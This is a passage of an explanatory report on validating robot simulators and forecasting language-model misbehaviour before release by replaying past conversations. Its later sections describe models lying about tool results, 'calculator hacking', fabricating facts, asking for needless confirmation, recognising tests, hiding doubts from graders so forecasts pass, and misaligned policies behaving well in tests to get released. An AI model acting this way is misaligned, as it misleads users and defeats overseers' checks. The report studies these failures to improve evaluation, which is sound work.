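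They didn't test these explanations by lengthening the plans and measuring the gap again. Their world model also kept learning from new experience as the policy changed, whereas Singh's simulators stayed fixed while the policies trained in them. If the policy tried something that worked only in the model, the next round of data could correct the model's error. Some methods for repairing simulators also rely on updating the simulator and the policy together.

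The small gap on the pendulum also may not carry over to harder tasks. On a simulated running dog with 38 controls, Spieler and Behnke studied a related planner that looks three steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of all later reward. Its estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end. A short plan limits errors in the predicted motion but makes the planner depend more on its estimate of later reward.

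### Conditions that favour exploitation

Four conditions recur in these experiments: missing failure data, long simulated runs, policies that move outside the training data, and deterministic models. They often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the exploitation.

Ha and Schmidhuber compared more and less deterministic models by varying the temperature of the learned game and measuring the resulting controllers both there and in the real game. Raising the temperature clearly reduced exploitation. But the least random version of the learned game also had no fireballs, so the controller trained there never encountered the main cause of failure. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of unpredictable outcomes from the benefit of having fireballs at all. Yin and colleagues also report that random variation in the generated video made policies more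 robust. They hypothesize that it works by showing the policy several plausible futures.

There is good evidence that missing failure data affects a simulator's predictions. Yin and colleagues trained one video model on six hours of demonstrations and another on six hours of robot play, then measured how much their predictions differed visually from real video. For missed grasps, the error was 0.080 with demonstrations and 0.066 with play, where lower is better. For successful attempts, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.084 and 0.082. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested how faithfully seven world models simulate the failures of robot policies, and found substantial gaps.

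It is less certain that missing failures lead policies to exploit simulator errors. In the PlayWorld experiments, policies did better on the real arm after training in the play model, but the full play dataset was also five times as large, at 30 hours. More data alone is an unlikely explanation, since extra demonstrations improved prediction only marginally. For ANYmal D, the evidence for the link is Singh's diagnosis. Adding varied data is also not guaranteed to help. A model trained on data from people handling the objects freely, without a task, evaluated policies less accurately than the one trained on demonstrations, possibly because the people's movements were too unlike the policies'.

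Long runs give prediction errors more time to grow, as the simulation lemma suggests. Singh confirmed this by training some simulators to predict one step ahead from true states and others to predict eight steps from their own output. On recordings not used in training, the one-step simulators had 10% less error than the others after one step, but twice as much after 100 steps and five times as much after 368. Spieler and Behnke varied only the length of the plans in trained systems and found that longer plans did worse on some tasks. Both comparisons are controlled, but they measure prediction error and performance, not how much more a policy exploits a simulator when the runs get longer. The successful game controller trained in runs averaging 918 steps, so long runs don't always lead to exploitation.

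Policies that reach situations outside the training data are a concern because a learned model has nothing to base its predictions on there. A policy trained in the real environment learns to avoid a bad shortcut because trying it gives a bad result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that training in a fixed learned model lacks this correction. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) states that exploitation is concentrated in regions where the model is uncertain because it has seen little data. Its experiments measure the model's errors in these regions but don't test whether policies exploit them.

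Singh's distances fit this account, but they come from a diagnosis after the fact and could as easily be a result of exploitation as a cause, since a policy that has found an error that raises its reward will stay near it. Distance is also not always harmful. The game's world model learned only from random play, yet its best controller survived about five times as long as random play in the real game, so it must often have reached situations that were rare in the recordings.

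## Measuring how well simulated results predict real ones

Developers can check how far to trust simulated scores by running several policies both in the simulator and in reality and seeing whether the differences between the policies' scores match. The closer the match, the higher the simulator's predictivity. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) argue that predictivity matters more than realism because researchers use simulators mainly to decide which of two methods is better.

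### Three measures

Suppose developers have tested *n* policies in both places. Let *s*ᵢ be the simulated score of policy *i* and *r*ᵢ its real score, with averages *s̄* and *r̄*. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

correlation = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / √( Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² × Σ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)² )

The correlation between simulated and real scores is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if they have no linear relation. A simulator that overrates every policy by 20 points still has a correlation of 1.

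Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the policies. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between policy *i*'s simulated and real ranks, and there are no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Swapping two neighbours lowers this figure by the same amount whether their real scores differ by half a point or by 30.

The mean maximum rank violation does depend on the size of the mistake. Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). For each policy, they look at all the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and take the largest difference in real score. They then average these differences over the policies:

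mean maximum rank violation = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| if the simulator orders *i* and *j* wrongly, otherwise 0 )

A value of zero means the simulator ranks no pair of policies in the wrong order. The value is 10 points for warehouse policies A and B, because the simulator reverses their order and their real results differ by 10 points.

The choice of measure matters a lot for Hickok's five robot-arm policies. Their simulated and real success rates have a correlation of 0.90, a rank correlation of 1 and a mean maximum rank violation of 0, but the simulator overestimated the success rates by 21 percentage points on average.

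### Nine navigation models in a scanned laboratory

Kadian and colleagues studied Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces for training robots to navigate. A 2019 contest had ranked its entries only in Habitat, and the team wanted to know whether such a ranking would hold on a real robot.

They trained nine models by reinforcement learning, each for 500 million steps, in scans of 72 buildings. Three models used a depth camera, three used a colour camera, and three used depth estimated from colour images. They also varied how much random error they added to the robot's movements and what happened when it hit a wall.

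The robot's task was to reach a point whose distance and direction it always knew. At each step it could turn 30 degrees, move 25 centimetres forward or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. The researchers arranged cardboard boxes in a 6.5-by-10-metre room in three different layouts, scanned each layout and loaded the scans into Habitat. Every model made the same 15 trips three times in the real room and three times in the replica, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated ones take less than a minute.

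With settings close to those of the contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The contest also used a path score from 0 to 1, which gives more credit for shorter routes. The correlation between simulated and real path scores was 0.60, but the simulator still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

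Much of the problem came from the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. The path score then counted the straight line between the start and end of that step, even if the line passed through the wall. The models learned to use this to cut corners, and some of their routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible one. The trick fails on the real robot, which stops when its bumper touches something.

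The published path scores fit this explanation. With sliding on, Habitat overestimated real scores by an average of 0.16 for the three models trained with sliding and 0.08 for the other six. But three models is a small sample, and those three also trained without random movement errors, which may have contributed to the difference.

The researchers then looked for better simulator settings while keeping the models and the real results fixed. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of movement error. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error, which differed from the contest settings only in sliding. Turning sliding off raised the success correlation to 0.844 and the path-score correlation to 0.875, and left 5 pairs in the wrong order. The mean maximum rank violation, calculated from the published path scores, fell from 0.11 to 0.04. The model that did best in reality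 came first under both settings, but its lead grew from 0.01 to 0.06.

Adding movement errors to the simulation brought no improvement, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of movement errors didn't match conditions in the room, in which case it was better to leave the errors out.

### Would the tuned simulator predict a tenth model?

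The researchers chose the setting, out of 22, with the highest correlation across nine models, then reported the correlation for the same nine. The reported 0.844 is therefore probably somewhat too high, for the same reasons that a winning policy's score tends to be. It is also imprecise, since the usual 95% interval with nine models runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Nobody knows how well the correlation would hold for other models or another room, because the study tested neither.

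Turning off sliding deserves more trust than the figure. Engineers could have justified it just by looking at the robot's bumper, so it should help with other models too. The finding that simulated movement errors don't help is based only on the correlations, and may hold only for these nine models or this room.

A simple check would be to choose the settings with eight models, predict the ninth's real results, and repeat this for each model in turn. That would show whether the tuned simulator also predicts results for other models of the same kind. Developers would learn much less about a tenth model trained in the tuned simulator, because it could exploit a different flaw. None of the nine had trained with the final combination of settings or in the replica of the room.

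### Learned evaluators in 2026

Habitat needed a scan of the room, but a world model that generates video needs only a starting image. Several groups now use such models to evaluate policies for robot arms. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy responds to those images. A person or a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, then judges the video.

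*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real robot results. It tested eight policies on starting images from RoboArena, a benchmark that gathers real robot tests from many places. Over 4,186 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, the policies' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The judge awarded up to five points for progress. When it scored runs only as success or failure, the rank correlation fell to 0.922.

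Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, got a much less encouraging result on the same benchmark. They compared a world model's scores with real scores for seven RoboArena policies. Six of the policies had similar real scores, between 0.35 and 0.46, and among these six the correlation was 0.05. World models can sometimes separate policies, though. On a towel-folding task, one fine-tuned on robot play reached a correlation of 0.89.

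The seventh policy scored only 0.05 in reality, and one such outlier can produce a high correlation by itself. A simulator that gave that policy a low score and the other six the same higher score couldn't rank those six at all, but its correlation with the real scores of all seven would still be 0.97. Its rank correlation would be only 0.61. RoboWorld's rank correlation was 0.970, so it must have ranked the other six at least partly correctly.

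The real ranking is uncertain too. After 5,106 real trials, Badithela and colleagues still couldn't separate the best five of the seven policies with 90% confidence. The leaderboard's method still puts those five in a definite order, and that order changed between 2,450 and 5,106 trials. An evaluator that reproduces such a ranking exactly may be reproducing some differences that are due to chance.

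Some other high correlations don't involve real robots. *BWM* (2026) compares several world models against RoboTwin, a physics simulator, using five versions of one policy trained on between 10% and 100% of the available data. BWM's correlation with RoboTwin was 0.978, and that of an earlier model, Ctrl-World, was 0.986. With only five versions, the 95% interval around 0.978 runs from about 0.70 to 0.999, so the difference is little evidence that Ctrl-World predicts better.

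The BWM evaluation also used a real robot arm, but with one policy on six tasks. It therefore measures how well a world model predicts which tasks are hard for a policy, not which policy is better. BWM scored 0.908 and Ctrl-World 0.19. Adding failed attempts to the training data lowered BWM's predicted average success rate from 87% to 59%, much closer to the real rate of 51%.

| World model | What it had to predict | Reference | Correlation |
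|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | 8 policies | Real robots | 0.989 |
| World model tested by Badithela and colleagues | 6 similar policies | Real robots | 0.05 |
| BWM | 5 versions of one policy | RoboTwin simulator | 0.978 |
| Ctrl-World | The same 5 versions | RoboTwin simulator | 0.986 |
| BWM | 6 tasks for one policy | Real robot | 0.908 |
| Ctrl-World | The same 6 tasks | Real robot | 0.19 |

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined individual runs, again with RoboTwin as the reference. Four policies made 240 attempts at tasks for two-armed robots, and 144 attempts failed. The researchers fed the recorded movements to their own world model, DreamTrue, and to Ctrl-World, and people judged the generated videos. Ctrl-World showed 26 of the 144 failures as successes, typically by completing a grasp that had failed. DreamTrue showed 12 of the failures as successes. The policies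 never saw the generated images, so the test doesn't show how a policy would have continued after a false success.

World models also overestimate success when compared with real robots. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and real success rates on four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket. Rival models often predicted too many successes, and GigaWorld-1 came closer to the real rates. The paper's headline 14.9% improvement, however, is in an average of six video metrics, such as image quality and how closely the arm follows its intended path.

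Video metrics can be a poor guide to how well a world model evaluates policies. Ma and colleagues compared many metrics with human ratings of whether generated runs reached the right outcome. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with those ratings, because a world model can score well on it by producing a still picture that doesn't reflect the robot's movements.

### Why accuracy depends on the policy

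A simulator's error depends on which situations a policy reaches, as the warehouse example of early and late braking shows. A correlation between simulated and real results that was measured on one set of policies therefore may not hold for another set, even in the same simulator.

Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared five neural networks that turn camera images into information a robot policy can use. For each network and each of four tasks, they trained one policy on simulated demonstrations and tested it in simulation, then trained another on real demonstrations and tested it on a real robot. The correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.895, partly because some tasks were easier than others in both settings. Within single tasks, correlations calculated from the published success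 rates range from 0.66 to 0.79, which is still useful for choosing a network.

The researchers then ran the policies from simulation on the real robots. In simulation, these policies had succeeded 80% to 97% of the time at moving an arm to a set position and 70% to 87% of the time at picking up a bottle. On the real robots, all of them failed every time at both tasks. The simulated scores were the same as in the earlier comparison, and only the policies run on the real robots differed. These policies had learned by imitating demonstrations instead of maximising a simulated score, so a simulator can mispredict badly even when nothing has pushed the policies to exploit it.

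Some policies trained in simulation did transfer to the real world. In a fifth task, a mobile robot had to find the place shown in a photograph. One policy succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 90% of the time in a real apartment.

The correlation between simulated and real results also depended on how closely the simulator matched the real setup. It fell from 0.895 to −0.475 when Silwal and colleagues replaced their own simulated tasks with an existing benchmark of similar but not identical tasks.

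World models can also be accurate for familiar movements and wrong for new ones. Li and colleagues shifted the end points of recorded robot arm movements so that the gripper might miss its target, and called the altered movements counterfactual. Six world models generated videos of 160 of these movements, and three people checked each video for errors, such as an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper had missed it.

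An early version of DreamTrue reproduced recorded movements more accurately than a rival, GE-Sim 2.0, by every measure of image accuracy in the study. But on the altered movements it made interaction errors in 48% of the videos, compared with 7.5% for GE-Sim 2.0. Further training that penalised such errors reduced DreamTrue's rate to about 6%. The test with altered movements is more relevant to a pre-deployment gate, because a new policy is likely to make movements that nobody has recorded, as the failing policies did in Singh's audit of a walking robot.

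### Five good predictions and a sixth

A hypothetical example shows what can happen to a well-validated gate. Developers have five warehouse policies, including policy A, that all brake early. They never tuned any of them in the simulator, and they have tested each one thoroughly on the real floor. They then train a sixth policy, C, in the simulator until it brakes as late as the simulated floor allows.

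| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 48% |
| Second | 60% | 61% |
| Third | 68% | 66% |
| Fourth | 74% | 75% |
| A | 80% | 80% |
| C, trained in the simulator | 97% | 45% |

For the first five policies, the correlation is 0.99, the rank correlation is 1 and the mean maximum rank violation is 0. Adding C lowers the correlation to 0.04 and the rank correlation to 0.14, and raises the mean maximum rank violation to 23 points. The simulator still orders 10 of the 15 pairs correctly, but all five reversed pairs involve C, the policy the gate would release. C is 35 points worse than A.

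The developers' figure of 0.99 correctly measured how well the simulator predicts real results for policies that brake early, but they then relied on it for a policy that brakes late. Validating the simulator again on more early-braking policies would have made them more confident in the same wrong decision.

### Where to spend a few real trials

Ten deliveries on the real floor would usually be enough to reveal C's failure. If C succeeded 97% of the time, the chance of fewer than seven successes in ten deliveries would be about 0.01%. At its actual success rate of 45%, the chance is about 90%.

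Telling two similar policies apart takes far more trials. To distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 78%, developers would need about 6,500 real deliveries by each policy, assuming the usual 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal policies does little harm, so developers who can run only a few trials should first test the policy they are about to release, especially if it trained in the simulator or behaves differently from earlier ones.

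When developers want to rank a whole set of policies, AnyRank can allocate the real trials. Developers first choose the risk they will accept of any mistake in the ranking, such as 10%. The method divides this risk among all pairs of policies, and a pair with a larger share needs less evidence to settle. After each trial, it updates the evidence with a statistical test that remains valid however often developers look at the results. Once the evidence settles a pair, its share passes to the others. The next trial tends to go to an unsettled pair with a large share, and to whichever policy in that pair has had fewer trials. Developers can stop at any time, and the method leaves policies unranked if it can't yet separate them.

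Developers can use simulated scores to choose how to divide the allowed risk of a wrong ranking among pairs of policies at the start. Pairs with widely separated simulated scores get larger shares, so that they can be ranked quickly and their shares reassigned to harder pairs. The developers must fix this initial division before the first real trial. A bad simulator can then waste trials, but it can't raise the risk of a wrong ranking above the chosen limit, provided that the trials are independent and come from the same range of conditions.

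On four RoboArena policies, AnyRank needed about half as many real trials as a standard method that never passes the risk on. Most of the saving didn't depend on simulation. In the towel-folding task, where the world model's correlation was 0.89, AnyRank needed 204 trials without the simulated scores and 195 with them.

### Rules for automated driving

Regulators of automated driving accept simulation results as evidence only if the manufacturer has compared the simulator with physical tests. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation to verify their safety concept, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a test track or in traffic. They must state what the simulator covers, show that it is valid for the relevant scenario, and show how its results correlate with physical tests.

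The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, has more detailed requirements. The manufacturer must show what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how much skill its users need, and how well it suits its purpose. The manufacturer must also validate both individual parts, such as the sensor and vehicle models, and the complete set of tools, estimate the remaining uncertainty, and keep every version of the tools that produced evidence for approval.

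Neither regulation sets a minimum correlation. A single figure would be hard to justify, since the same simulator's correlation can fall from 0.99 to 0.04 when one more policy is added to the set. Validating a simulator scenario by scenario helps, but new driving software trained in the simulator may behave differently in a familiar scenario from the software used for validation, so the physical tests need to include the new software.

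## Replaying past conversations to test a language model before release

A company that runs a chatbot can build a simulator from its record of past conversations by having a new model answer messages that people sent to the old one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and describes how it does it in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

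### From old conversations to a forecast

The developers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message, and the new model, called the candidate, writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the developers add any important new kinds to their list. For each kind on the list, they write instructions for a language model that grades the replies, and freeze those instructions. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the developers compare the share flagged with the forecast.

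Each rollout is a single reply, so no language model has to play the user. This avoids the overly polite simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues found, but the recorded user can't react to the candidate's reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all in versions that write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. The team left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search.

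### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Developers may first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

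The contrast is smaller if we include the cases with little change, which developers can't exclude in advance. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. Challenging Prompts missed six large changes. Three of them involved extremist content, where it found no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change.

For GPT-5.4, the team also tried the simplest possible forecast, which is that every rate stays where it was with the previous model, GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast rate *p* against the *K* replies that the grader flagged among *N* real ones:

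loss = −[*K* × log *p* + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The loss is lower when the forecast makes the observed count more probable. Deployment simulation had a lower loss than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it had no overall advantage. It helped more where rates changed more. Its forecasts were closer to the real rate, measured as a ratio, in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

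A few categories largely determined the average. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

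The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted a threefold rise. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Compared with the old rate, the forecast implied that the behaviour would become six times rarer, but it became three times as common.

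Most forecasts were much closer than that. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which means predicting 15 or 6.7 cases when the real number is 10. That may be accurate enough to decide which problems to work on first, but a gate that relies on a single category needs to allow for the occasional huge error.

The evidence is also weaker than it would be if all the forecasts had been made in advance. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates used for the check. It later corrected two mistakes, one of which had made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues report all three stages, and the simulation did not significantly beat that assumption at any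 of them.

According to OpenAI, the method can't reliably detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

The only evidence that the audit can catch new kinds of misbehaviour comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found afterwards that the audit would have caught it before release. They knew of no other new kind of misalignment in this traffic.

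### Two sources of forecast error

A forecast can fail because people's conversations change after the release, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. If the replay were perfect, this rate would match the real one apart from sampling noise. The error therefore splits into two factors:

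forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate in GPT-5.4's own replayed conversations) × (rate in those replayed conversations ÷ real rate)

The first factor reflects the change in conversations, because the recorded messages differ while the model and the replay system stay the same. The second reflects the replay environment. If older conversations double a rate and the replay halves it, the two factors cancel and the forecast will be right by accident.

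The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that serves real users. The team has since fixed this, but web searches and other tools whose results change over time are harder to reproduce.

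Developers can run a similar check before a release by using the current model to replay its own past conversations. But a replay that is accurate for the current model could still be wrong for a candidate that uses its tools differently.

The team also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations to 2.44 with these older ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so it rarely put a model in the situations where such failures occur. The old conversations were still useful for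 predicting most ordinary chat failures.

### Evaluation awareness

In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted some diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, cite this as an example of a test failing when the tested system can recognise it. Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

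Replayed conversations should contain fewer clues that they are tests, since real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each complete transcript as real use or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

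| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The classifier easily spotted the traditional evaluations, which included exam questions, coding benchmarks and invented scenarios that tempt a model to cheat. It often relied on obvious features, such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly testing the chatbot informally or asking for help with homework. The comparison doesn't cover every older method, and OpenAI notes that many of its own traditional evaluations also use real messages and aren't easy to spot in this way.

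In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. When a new model continues an older model's conversations, the earlier replies are in the older model's style, which might be a clue that the conversation is a test. The experiment doesn't measure how often a new model would notice this.

Other models can also recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well 12 models could separate evaluation transcripts from real ones. Given a random evaluation and a random real conversation, the four open-source models would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The frontier models also did well above chance.

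Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, without mentioning a test, so a low rate of such mentions is weak reassurance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares mentions of testing in safety evaluations with those in real traffic, warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

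### Simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests. Developers usually can't restore every outside system to its earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, GPT-5.4, write the replies that the tools would have given. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to coding agents, and gave the tool simulator four aids:

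- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical reply
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one that used simulated tools. The discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

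The team reached this result over eight rounds of tuning, in which AI agents alternately improved the instructions for the simulator and for the discriminator. Improving both was better than tuning the simulator against a fixed discriminator. But the final figure only measures how well the simulator fools one discriminator, and because the two share an underlying model, they may also share some blind spots. A different discriminator, tested on tasks not used in the tuning, might find clues that this one missed.

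A tool reply can also look real but be false. If the simulator invents a message that all tests passed, the discriminator may accept it even though the candidate's code doesn't work. Running commands in the saved code reduces this risk for anything that doesn't depend on the outside world. Encouragingly, GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour with simulated tools roughly matched its real rates.

But this check used the model that had produced the original runs. Williams and colleagues point out that the original run helps less when a new model takes a substantially different path. The tool simulator is therefore probably least accurate for the candidates whose behaviour has changed most, just as the learned simulators failed on movements nobody had recorded.

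### Revising candidates until the forecast passes

OpenAI has already used deployment simulation to inform mitigations and release decisions. Its developers could go further and revise each candidate model until every forecast fell below a limit. Williams and colleagues didn't test this, so what follows is analysis rather than a result from their study.

If developers choose the candidate with the lowest forecast, sampling noise would tend to make that forecast too low. Suppose ten candidates all produce a behaviour 10 times per 100,000 replies. If the developers replay 100,000 conversations with each, the lowest count would be only about 5. They could correct this by replaying fresh conversations with the chosen candidate before releasing it.

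Fresh conversations wouldn't help if a candidate had learned to fail in ways the graders miss. The grader for fabricated facts flags a reply that presents something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates otherwise. A candidate could stop triggering it by fabricating less or by leaving its doubts out of its reasoning, and either change would lower the forecast. The check after release wouldn't distinguish the two, because the developers use the same grader there. If the candidate had only stopped writing down its doubts, the forecast and the measured rate would agree, but both would be too low.

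Automatic checks can misjudge a large share of conversations even when the agent hasn't been tuned to pass them. Zhou and colleagues had people play airline and retail customers and judge the conversations. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successes, and a third of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. The check compared database records rather than using a language model, but an agent tuned to pass it could still get worse at doing what customers wanted.

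A candidate could also be tuned to outdated conversations. Developers might remove a failure from every situation in last month's traffic, while a new feature leads people to make requests that rarely appear in it. The old model also wrote all the earlier replies in the recorded conversations, so a replay that includes only the candidate's next reply may not reveal that the candidate encourages emotional dependence little by little over ten replies. GPT-5.4's real rate of encouraging unhealthy reliance was three times the forecast, though nobody has shown that this was the reason.

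A candidate tested with simulated tools could come to depend on replies that real tools wouldn't give. Suppose the tool simulator usually returns a harmless error message when the agent carelessly tries to delete files. Revisions that make the agent take more risks would then look safe. The developers would probably notice this mistake, and the one with stale conversations, because the real rates would exceed the forecasts, but by then the model would already be in use.

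Developers can reduce this pressure by discarding failing candidates instead of training against the graders, and by telling the people who train the model only whether it passed. Neither measure corrects a grader that consistently misses something.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

Experiments with simulated users come closest to testing this kind of pressure. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small language model in conversation with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people wrote to chatbots. Everything else stayed the same, including the two language models that scored the conversations.

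They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants at once and to choose the better reply at every turn. The first three rows of the table give the judges' average scores out of 100. The last row shows how often people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one.

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with simulator based on real messages |
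|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Simulator based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another such simulator, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points in that simulator, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. It would have passed a release test based on this simulator by a large margin. The test also couldn't have distinguished it from the assistant trained on more realistic users, which scored almost the same, although people preferred the latter in 57.3% of direct comparisons.

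Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the role-playing simulator's predictable, cooperative behaviour. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, and the assistant had little practice with that. The judges may also have contributed, since they supplied both the training reward and the simulated scores, which could be why the assistant gained 12 points even with the other two simulators. But the assistant that people did prefer was trained with the same judges, so the judges alone can't explain the difference between the two assistants.

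The study used a small model and only writing tasks in the trial with people. On a separate benchmark, the researchers found no significant difference between the two assistants in mathematics and coding, where a reply is more often either right or wrong. The result also doesn't show that training with the role-playing simulator made the assistant worse, because the interval for its win rate, 46.5% to 54.9%, includes 50%.

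Other work is more encouraging. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the UserRL project trained agents with simulated users, and tests with real people confirmed the gains. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a simulator trained on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. All nine were language models, so this is evidence that the gains carry over to other simulators, but not that they carry over to people.

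### Policies that can't tell a test from deployment

The candidates considered so far only drift towards whatever behaviour passes the tests. A misaligned policy might also deliberately behave well in tests to get released. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) use game theory in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* to work out when testing can still help against such a policy.

In their model, a developer runs *N* tests and then decides whether to release the policy. In each test and after release, the policy chooses between a good action and a bad one. After release, a misaligned policy gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. What happens in the tests doesn't directly affect its payoff, which is zero if the developer doesn't release it.

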